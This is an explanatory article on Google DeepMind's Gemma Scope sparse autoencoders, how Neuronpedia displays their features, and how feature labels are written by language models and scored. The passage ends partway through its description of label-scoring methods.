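# Neuronpedia and Other Public Browsers for Gemma Scope Features

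## What did Google DeepMind release as Gemma Scope?

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that split a language model's internal activity into separate pieces, called features, that people can try to interpret. Google DeepMind published it on July 31, 2024, for Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. The collection contains more than 30 million features. Neuronpedia, an independent website, lets people browse them without programming. Each feature has a page with text that activates it and a short machine-written label. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models. Both releases are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output.

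### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Gemma 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, so its layers all work on one running list, the residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds back the results of two computations. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind the release, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

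Activations are hard to interpret one number, or neuron, at a time because most neurons don't stand for a single thing. Researchers once hoped they would, according to Google DeepMind's launch post, *Gemma Scope* (2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

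Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. A list of 3,000 numbers can represent only 3,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most text, a model can therefore store more features than it has numbers, though the features interfere with one another somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models is due to superposition, and that merely rotating a set of perfectly separate directions also makes neurons polysemantic.

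Bricken and colleagues found another reason a neuron may respond to more than one feature. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

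### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed mixture of all the numbers in the list, and the SAE's job is to rebuild any activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. It has two halves:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

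The encoder, on the first line, takes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a raw score for every feature. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of those scores to zero, which gives $\mathbf{f}$, the strength of each feature on this token. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. These columns form the dictionary, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in $\mathbf{x}$.

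Gemma Scope uses a version of $\sigma$ that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, the JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

$H$ is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. A score $z$ above the threshold $\theta$ passes through untouched, and a score below it becomes zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which it acquires in training. The training loss is

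$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a charge of $\lambda$ for every active feature, whatever its strength.

Suppose each of a model's activations is a list of three numbers, and the SAE has four features, whose meanings are invented for this example. All biases are zero and every threshold is 1. The encoder scores a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. The activation is (3.4, 3.7, 2).

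| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Strength after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, French places | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B, cooking | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, questions | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D, computer code | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −5.0 | 0 |

For feature A the sum is 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0. Feature B's small positive score falls below the threshold, so it is set to zero. The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2 × (0, 0, 1), which gives (3, 4, 2). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The original's first number, 3.4, is no use by itself because it mixes a large contribution from A with a small one from B.

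Whether it was right to drop B depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 0.3, dropping B leaves two active features and a loss of 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, while keeping it would remove the error but give a loss of 0.9. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, keeping B is better because the loss is 0.3 with it and 0.45 without it. No setting is correct in itself, so Google DeepMind released several SAEs of varying sparsity for each location in the model.

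Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative scores, so faint false positives like B survive. Lowering the encoder biases can remove them, but it also weakens the real signals. In the example, lowering all four biases by 1 leaves A at 4 and C at 1. The reconstruction falls to (2.4, 3.2, 1), and the squared error rises to 2.25, nine times what it was. Many earlier SAEs also penalized the total strength of the features (the L1 penalty), which similarly pushes strengths down.

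Counting active features makes training difficult, because training follows small changes in the loss, and a tiny shift in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given token. The average loss over a lot of text does change smoothly, since some scores always land close to the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from those scores alone. On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. Human and automatic interpretability ratings were about equal for the features of all three designs.

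Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents", which distinguishes them from the concepts that the language model supposedly uses. Earlier papers had used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful because whether the two match is an open question. But the launch post uses the term "learned features", and "feature" is the usual word among people who browse them. Here, "feature" means a learned direction together with its activation, which may not correspond to a human concept.

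### What the collection contains

Gemma Scope covers three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The dictionaries range in width (number of features) from about 16,000 to about 1 million.

| Gemma 2 model | Every layer, all three sites | Selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16K and 65K | 33K to 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
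| 9B base (42 layers) | 16K and 131K | 33K to 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B chat version | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

Layer numbers start at zero. The second column adds up to 408 SAEs, the source of the often-quoted "more than 400". Including all the sparsity variants, the total is over 2,000. The count of 30 million features excludes the variants, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the features probably overlap.

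Some of that overlap comes from feature splitting, in which one feature of a narrow dictionary becomes several more specialised features in a wider one. A narrow dictionary might have a single feature for punctuation, where a wider one has separate features for commas, question marks and closing brackets. A million features therefore don't represent a million separate concepts. The training penalty on each active feature may be part of the reason for splitting. If "red" and "triangle" often occur together, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for two separate features but only $\lambda$ for a single "red triangle" feature, so a wide SAE may use its extra features for common combinations rather than new concepts. Lieberum and colleagues consider this plausible and say it is unclear whether it helps or hurts in practice. The SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, whose widths double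 from 16K up to 524K, were released largely so that others can study feature splitting.

The release also includes one set of transcoders, for the 2B model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation rather than only describe the result. This helps researchers trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to an answer, because the direct connections between transcoder features become simple multiplications once attention is held fixed. Putting these first transcoders into the model damaged its predictions more than the MLP SAEs did at equal sparsity, the reverse of what earlier researchers had found in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list possible reasons, including errors in their own implementation, but don't settle on one.

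Every SAE in the collection reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. The standard test is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Predictions worsened most when the residual stream was reconstructed, where even small errors affect all later computation. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English. SAEs trained on the base model worked nearly as well on the chat model by this test, though less well on raw reconstruction error.

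### What it cost, and why outsiders had not done it

A university group could train a single SAE. Lieberum and colleagues report that training an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, a full training run over 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

The difficulty is in supplying that run with data and repeating it for many SAEs. The team first had to generate the activations, and 8 billion tokens' worth from one site in one layer of the 9B model fills about 100 tebibytes of disk. All the sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models need about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20. Regenerating the activations for every run would save space, but by the team's calculations one regeneration costs at least ten times as much as 10 to 100 days of storage. The disks must also be fast. SAEs are so shallow that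 each training step takes very little time, and a single run on the 9B model needs more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep the chips busy. The team built a system of shared servers so that several runs could use the same reads. They also had to repeat the runs at different sparsity levels for every layer and site.

The project used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 or, according to the launch post, about 15% of what went into training Gemma 2 9B. Earlier work on larger modern models had usually covered the residual stream at only a single layer, and the model was often proprietary, so outsiders could not build on the results. Google DeepMind put the Gemma Scope weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with attribution. Gemma 2 has a separate custom licence.

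### Gemma Scope 2

The second collection appeared on December 19, 2025. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which are the base and chat versions of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The launch post, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the first project's, and over 1 trillion trained parameters.

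Several of the changes address known faults. JumpReLU SAEs tend to have a few features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These were rare, fewer than about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found them harder to interpret. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on features that fire too often and reports that it can eliminate this group entirely.

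Feature absorption is a subtler fault, and a worse one for anyone relying on labels. A general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires on them instead. A feature for words that start with S might fire on nearly all of them but not on "snake", which has its own feature. The remedy is Matryoshka training, named after the nesting dolls. The first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part that includes the first must do the same, and so on, which forces general features to stay general. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's post to other researchers, says only that earlier work has documented that the method reduces absorption. The launch post makes the stronger claim that the method "resolves certain flaws".

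The second collection also covers chat models better. Most SAEs in the first collection were for base models, and even the few for chat models were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For the second, McDougall and colleagues had the Gemma 3 chat models answer real user prompts, then fine-tuned the SAEs on those conversations.

Some features may spread across several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer captures only a fragment. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for four layers at once, and, for the two smallest model sizes, cross-layer transcoders, which approximate all of the model's MLPs together. Its single-layer transcoders come with an optional direct linear path from input to output, which improved reconstruction and let the features describe the nonlinear part. The team had already made basic research on SAEs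 a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2. For looking up features connected to a particular behaviour, it recommends the residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on a typical token.

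## What does a Neuronpedia feature page show?

A feature page on Neuronpedia shows example texts, a label, the next words that the feature makes more likely, and how often the feature fires. Visitors can also type in their own text to see whether the feature fires on it.

### How the site came to host Gemma Scope

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The site began with data and code from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of neuron data, according to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). At first, visitors explained neurons as part of a game. Lin closed the game in early 2024 and rebuilt the site around SAEs, with the researcher Joseph Bloom setting the direction. Researchers were publishing SAEs in many places and formats, which made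 them hard to compare. In March 2024 the site opened a public API so programs could look up features too.

Neuronpedia hosted the interactive demo when Google DeepMind launched Lieberum and colleagues' Gemma Scope that July. The demo introduces beginners to interpretability using Gemma 2 2B and links to the full collection for people who already know what SAEs are. The December 2025 demo for McDougall and colleagues' second collection is for users with more knowledge. It focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model and links newcomers to the first demo.

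On March 31, 2025, between the two launches, Lin made the site's code and data public. The data took up more than 4 terabytes, covered 11 models, and included over 60 million features and similar objects, along with over 50 million labels. Anyone can now run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and SAEs.

Decode Research builds and operates the site, with Lin as the main contributor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*. The policy, last updated in January 2025, states that the site has no advertising and no plans to make money. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters, but not Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore helps fund a site that features several of its own research releases.

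### One feature, item by item

Feature 6548 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B is a good example because its meaning seems simple. Neuronpedia lists it under `gemma-2-2b/16-gemmascope-res-16k/6548`. The address gives the model, then the dictionary (here the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAE at layer 16, with about 16,000 features), then the feature's position in that dictionary. The position has no meaning, so feature 6549 may be unrelated to feature 6548, and feature 6548 in layer 17 is a different feature.

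A settings panel on the page shows the SAE's sparsity, which the address doesn't include. In this SAE, an average of 78 features are active on each token.

The page has three labels: "references to density in various contexts", "density" and "density of things". Each label appears with the names of the labelling method and the language model that wrote it. GPT-4o mini wrote the first label, and two versions of Google's Gemini wrote the others using a newer method. These three labels agree, but the same models wrote quite different ones for Neuronpedia's feature 16013 in layer 20: "specific names or terms related to various fields and concepts", "Follows unusual or non-English tokens" and "names, titles, and roles". Visitors can vote on a label, write their own or ask a language model for a new one.

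The top activations are the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. To find them, Neuronpedia runs the model over a large sample of text and takes the residual stream after layer 16 at every token. It then applies the SAE's encoder and threshold to compute how strongly the feature fires on each token. Visitors can read each example as a short snippet or in full.

Activation density is the percentage of tokens in the sample on which the feature fires at all. It is 0.384% for the density feature (the shared word is a coincidence). The sample has about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature fired on about 18,000 of them, and the top activations are only the strongest few. An average feature in this SAE should fire on about 0.48% of tokens (78 ÷ 16,384), so this one is fairly typical.

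### What the top logits measure

The page also lists the ten tokens that the feature most promotes and the ten that it most suppresses. A logit is the score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The model computes these scores in its last step by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, $\mathbf{W}_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Neuronpedia applies the same matrix to the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$, which is its column of the SAE's decoder:

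$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{d}$$

Each entry of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ belongs to one token, and the page lists the highest and lowest entries. These values don't depend on the model's input text.

The invented "French places" feature from the earlier example has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the row for "Paris" is (1, 1, 0), its value is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the row for "Python" is (−1, 0, 0.5), its value is −0.6. When the feature fires at strength 5, it directly adds 7 to the score for "Paris" and subtracts 3 from the score for "Python".

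The formula gives only the feature's direct effect, skipping everything between the feature's layer and the output. Gemma 2 2B has nine more layers after layer 16, and any of them may respond to the feature in ways that don't appear in the top logits. The formula also leaves out the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream just before the last step. That rescaling depends on everything else in the stream, so the 7 points in the example could be larger or smaller.

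Four features from Gemma 2 2B show how much the lists vary:

| Feature | Apparent subject | Most promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, 14906 | density, especially of electrons and particles | "density" 1.08, "Density" 0.99 | 0.085% |
| Layer 16, 6548 | density | "densities" 0.84, "density" 0.84, "packs" 0.83, "Denny" 0.82 | 0.384% |
| Layer 20, 14605 | double underscores, judging by the logits | `__` 1.66, `.__` 1.36 | 0.083% |
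| Layer 20, 16013 | unclear | `..\..\` 0.60, "Lons" 0.57, "tshell" 0.56 | 0.348% |

The list of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia's page for the double-underscore feature is easy to interpret because all ten tokens contain a double underscore and their values are high. For feature 16013, the values are low and close together, and the tokens have nothing obvious in common. Even a random direction would have ten highest-scoring tokens among the roughly 256,000 in Gemma 2's vocabulary, so a list of promoted tokens is not by itself evidence that a feature promotes anything in particular.

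Neuronpedia's clean list for the layer 1 feature may reflect the word the model has just read rather than the word it will write next. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into numbers at the start and to score them at the end. A feature in an early layer that detects the word "density" probably has a direction close to the word's own entry in that matrix, so "density" gets a high logit. The model still has 24 more layers to run before it scores the next token.

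Suppressed tokens can be informative too. On Neuronpedia, one feature in the Gemma 3 27B chat model has the label "documentation links and related topics". The feature's direction promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", which are typical headings in software documentation, but suppresses the word "documentation". The page shows the suppressed tokens' values without minus signs, so readers have to check the list's heading to see that these tokens are suppressed.

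### Similar features, live tests and comments

The page can also list the features whose directions are most similar to this one's, by default within the same dictionary. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares two directions regardless of length:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the earlier four-feature example, "French places" scores 0 against "cooking" and −1 against "computer code". The list makes it easy to find the similar features that feature splitting produces. But features with similar directions don't necessarily fire on the same text, because the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, has separate weights for each one.

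Everything on the page is stored data except the test box. A visitor types in text, a server runs it through the model and the SAE, and the page shows how strongly the feature activates on each token. Someone who doubts the label "density" could try a sentence about crowded cities that never uses the word, or one about a person named Denny. Neuronpedia doesn't store these tests. A steering button next to the box opens a tool that adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

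Visitors can comment on a feature, bookmark it or add it to a public list with a description, according to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*. The density feature has no comments and isn't on any list. The API also provides everything on a page as structured data, and other websites can embed a feature's dashboard.

### Where the examples come from

The examples on Neuronpedia come from a fixed sample of the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text that includes web pages, academic papers and computer code. Neuronpedia uses a version without the copyrighted parts. Google DeepMind trained the first collection's SAEs on billions of tokens of different text, which isn't public but is similar to the text used to train the original Gemma models. The settings panel can confuse readers about this because it lists the Pile twice, once for the page's examples and once among the SAE's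 own settings.

Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), the software that produces the pages, lets whoever runs it choose the text and the number of prompts. For the Gemma 2 2B features above, Neuronpedia used 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Its page for a Gemma 3 1B feature labeled "clarification or something incorrect" lists 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens, 21 times as many.

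The size of the sample makes little difference for a common feature. The Gemma 3 1B feature has a density of 1.063%, so it fired on about a million tokens. For a rare feature, size matters a great deal:

| The feature fires once in | Expected firings, Gemma 2 2B sample | Expected firings, Gemma 3 1B sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 47 | 1,006 |
| 1 million tokens | 4.7 | 101 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.5 | 10 |

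If firings were independent, a feature in the bottom row would have a 62% chance of never firing in the smaller sample. The real chance is higher because firings cluster, since a document that mentions a rare subject once tends to mention it again. When a feature has only a handful of examples, perhaps all from one document, its label can easily describe something accidental about that document. The density figure is little help in spotting such features because it has only three decimal places. A feature that fired on 20 tokens of the smaller sample would show 0.000%, the same as one that never fired.

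A feature can also be rare in the Pile but common in other text. One that responds to Polish grammar would have few examples on its page, even if it fires often on Polish text. Likewise, the density of a feature for computer code depends on how much code the sample contains.

The prompts are also only 128 tokens long, roughly a long paragraph, so the model never processes the end of a long document together with its beginning. If a feature needs several pages of context to fire, its examples will be missing or misleading. The test box can help with all these problems, but only if the visitor already has an idea of what to type.

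### Which Gemma dictionaries have pages

Neuronpedia covers the smaller Gemma 2 models best. The table lists only dictionaries that the site's own pages and announcements confirm, so it may be incomplete.

| Model | Dictionaries with pages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16K at all three sites; 65K and 1M for the residual stream | newer residual-stream labels (16K and 65K) at layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 |
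| Gemma 2 9B | 16K for attention; 16K and 131K for the residual stream | newer residual-stream labels at layers 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | residual stream, 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 | newer labels at all three layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | residual stream, 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 | first labels in November 2025 |
| Gemma 3, ten models | SAEs and transcoders, over 64 million features | some still missing in January 2026 |

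Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes the November 2025 update that the labels in the first four rows come from. The 27B model had no pages before then. The update covered only selected layers, so labels in different layers of the same model can differ in age and method.

Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) give the figure of 64 million for Gemma 3 in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. They were still uploading pages and labels for some models and expected to finish by February 14. The ten models have 376 layers in total, and for each layer Google DeepMind released dictionaries of both 16K and 262K features at three sites, plus transcoders in the same two widths. That makes about 420 million features, counting only one sparsity level and none of the extra widths, so at least five-sixths of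 Gemma Scope 2 probably existed only as weights to download in January 2026. Most of the first collection's sparsity variants are probably also available only as downloads, because each dictionary name on the site normally stands for a single sparsity setting.

Live testing is less widely available than the pages because it needs a running copy of the model, and the site has to run a separate server for each model. It is available for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The site's software can also apply the 2B base model's residual-stream SAEs to the 2B chat model, for which Google DeepMind trained no SAEs. The announcement of the 27B pages mentions only pages and labels, not live testing. Neuronpedia's page for Gemma 3 1B at first carried a notice that live inference was not available, but by late January 2026 Chanin and colleagues listed Gemma 3 among the models running on the site's new inference software.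 Lin has since replaced that software with a faster engine, and says in *Introducing* (2026) that it will let the site host larger models and allow more requests per user.

Researchers can make pages for a dictionary that has none. This takes an estimated 30 minutes to a few hours per SAE, depending on the hardware and model size, according to the project's setup instructions, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Researchers can put the results into a private copy of Neuronpedia, but they need to contact its developers to add them to the public site.

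## How does a feature get its label, and how is the label scored?

A language model writes the label after reading some of the feature's top activations and, in newer methods, a list of the tokens the feature promotes. Researchers call this auto-interp, short for automatic interpretation. To score a label, they give a language model the label but not the feature's data, and measure how well the model predicts where the feature fires. Scoring is optional, and Neuronpedia shows scores for only some of its labels.

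### The original method

The method comes from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to Neuronpedia's entry for the method, *oai_token-act-pair*, Johnny Lin adapted the code to newer models and otherwise kept the default prompts. The original prompt uses the word "neuron" for whatever is being labeled, which is probably why some labels of SAE features begin with "The neuron".

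According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the OpenAI team ran 50,000 text passages through GPT-2 XL and took the examples for each label from the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Strongly activating examples had worked better than random ones.

The prompt to GPT-4 lists each passage one token per line, with each token followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on it, as a whole number from 0 to 10. It then repeats the list without the tokens whose activation is zero, so that the few relevant tokens stand out. The instructions are to describe in a single sentence what activates the neuron, without listing example words. After a few solved examples, the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, "the main thing the neuron does is to find", which GPT-4 completes.

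*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints the prompt with a complete example. The activation is 2 on "information", 4 on "Internet" and "telecommunications", 6 on "networks", and 0 on the other tokens. The resulting label is "Terminologies related to computer networks". One of the solved examples has activations of 2 on "warm" and 6 on "affecting", and the answer given is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". This answer doesn't cover "warm", so the example may encourage the labelling model to ignore weak activations.

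The list doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. For example, OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describes a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron could be preparing the model to capitalize the next word, or it could be counting sentences, and the labelling model would get the same list in either case.

Neuronpedia first used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to write labels this way, and later used GPT-4o mini for many Gemma 2 features. Visitors can request labels from other models, and these sometimes agree closely. For one feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the labels from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 all describe phrases that explain something. But the choice of labelling model can change what the label is about, even when the method is the same. For a feature in the original Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma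 Scope, GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations".

### Adding the next token

In June 2025, Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) introduced a method that also uses evidence about the output. In May he had made a smaller change, adding the top logits to the OpenAI prompt and asking for shorter labels, according to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*. The June method has its own prompt, and its Neuronpedia entry, *np_max-act-logits*, describes it as an attempt to replicate the labelling that Anthropic used for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contribute to a model's next token.

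For each example passage, the labelling model receives the token on which the feature peaks, the next token, and the passage cut to 24 tokens around the peak. It also receives the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. If the tokens after the peak have a pattern, the model should answer with "say" followed by that pattern. The prompt includes examples of good short labels and of padding to avoid, and the software cleans up the answer.

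Lin gives three examples from the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B:

| Transcoder feature | Label with the older method | Label with the new method | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 5943 | a mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" | the top logits were all cities |
| Layer 20, 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" | the token after the peak was always "8" |
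| Layer 21, 11060 | 23 words of detail | "sounds" | the request for a short answer |

"Cities" is much easier to read than the label it replaced, but the two may describe different things. The older label was meant to summarise the text on which the feature fires, which may really be mixed, while the new one summarises what the feature promotes. Someone who types a list of cities into the test box might therefore see no activation, even if the label describes the feature's effect well.

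The label "say 8", by contrast, is based only on the example texts, in which an 8 came next. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had missed this pattern with the older method. Lin notes that the feature's top logits have nothing to do with the number 8. The label suggests that the feature causes the model to write an 8, but the examples alone can't establish that. The feature could have that effect through the five layers that follow layer 20, or it could fire where an 8 is likely without contributing to the prediction.

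If the feature does help produce the 8, it is an output-centric feature, which is better described by what it makes the model output next than by the text that triggers it. Lin calls these "say" features, and they are the main reason for the new method.

The new label, "sounds", improves on the older one mostly by being shorter. GPT-4o mini wrote it, and Lin considered the older label unnecessarily detailed and somewhat inaccurate. Short labels are especially useful in attribution graphs, which have little room for text. Neuronpedia ran the new method on the Gemma 2 2B transcoders in layers 16 to 25 and made the resulting labels the default in the graphs.

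Short labels can also be cryptic. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one layer 0 feature of Gemma 2 2B "con", apparently because of the word "non-consecutively". GPT-4.1 nano labeled the same feature "science/tech". A reader who sees only "con" has to open the examples to learn whether it means a prefix, a trick or a disadvantage.

Lin also concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it favours brevity and often works from lists of tokens instead of full passages. He hadn't found a clear case of this when he wrote the post. He gave no scores for the new labels, so the case for the method rested on examples.

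In an earlier test, in July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gave the labelling model the top logits, the activation strengths and instructions to reason step by step. None of these additions improved the scores significantly, and the labels tended to become vaguer. But the scores measured how well a label predicts where a feature fires, so correctly describing a feature's output would have done little to raise them. The same researchers found a feature in Pythia, another small language model, that fired on assorted function words and punctuation. The feature made sense only in light of the tokens it promoted, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The top logits probably help with features like that one and add clutter for many others.

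### The newer prompt and the models that use it

Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* uses the same evidence with fewer instructions and examples. It relies more on the labelling model's ability, and the site recommends it for Gemini 2.0 Flash or better. It otherwise keeps the same settings, using 24 tokens around each peak and the top ten logits.

Some labels on the site reveal how the prompt works because they contain the labelling model's entire reasoning instead of just its answer. In one of them, Neuronpedia has a feature whose examples are titles of books and films:

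| Peak token | Next token | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | of | *The Importance of Being Earnest* |
| Kill | a | *To Kill a Mockingbird* |
| Brief | History | *A Brief History of Time* |
| Silence | of | *The Silence of the Lambs* |

The software stored the labelling model's reasoning as part of the label, along with its final answer. In that reasoning, the model compares the lists, lists "Sincerely" and "thereof" alongside "of" among the promoted tokens, and gives the logits little weight. It then tries several phrasings, counting the words in them because the prompt asks for 3 to 20, and ends with "famous titles and their continuation". In a similar case on Neuronpedia, the labelling model quotes the rule against openings such as "words related to" before producing "Celtic languages and culture".

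Most labels from this method are only a few words long. A list of 20 recent labels for the Gemma 3 27B chat model includes "browser developer tools" and "legal representation", but also "M" and one long piece of reasoning that breaks off before reaching an answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, wrote all 20 labels. It also wrote the newer labels for Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B chat and Gemma 3 1B features where Neuronpedia's 2025 and 2026 pages list the labelling model. Visitors have labelled individual features with stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, a simpler variant of the labelling method that omits the logits. A stronger model doesn't always write a clearer label when the prompt requires a short one. For example, GPT-5 labelled one Gemma 2 9B feature "0".

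Some features have labels from both the OpenAI method and the newest one:

| Feature | OpenAI method | Newest method, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10, 110940 | "the word 'range' when it introduces a numerical range or measurement interval" (o4-mini) | "ranges of values and formats" |
| Gemma 2 9B chat, layer 20, 91357 | "phrases that describe examples, explanations, and levels of understanding related to situations or issues" (GPT-4o mini) | "explaining how or what" |

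For the 27B feature, Neuronpedia's older method produced the more precise label, possibly because o4-mini is a reasoning model. For the chat model's feature, the newer label is shorter and clearer. In both rows the labelling model changed along with the method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A plausible label can still describe a feature poorly. To test a label, researchers have a scoring model use it to make predictions, then compare those predictions with the feature's real behaviour. The three main methods differ in what the scoring model has to predict.

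In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scoring model reads the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, again from 0 to 10. A prompt in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) explains the task with a feature for vowels and the letters a to f. The correct answer is 10 for "a" and "e" and 0 for the others. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $s_i$:

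$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

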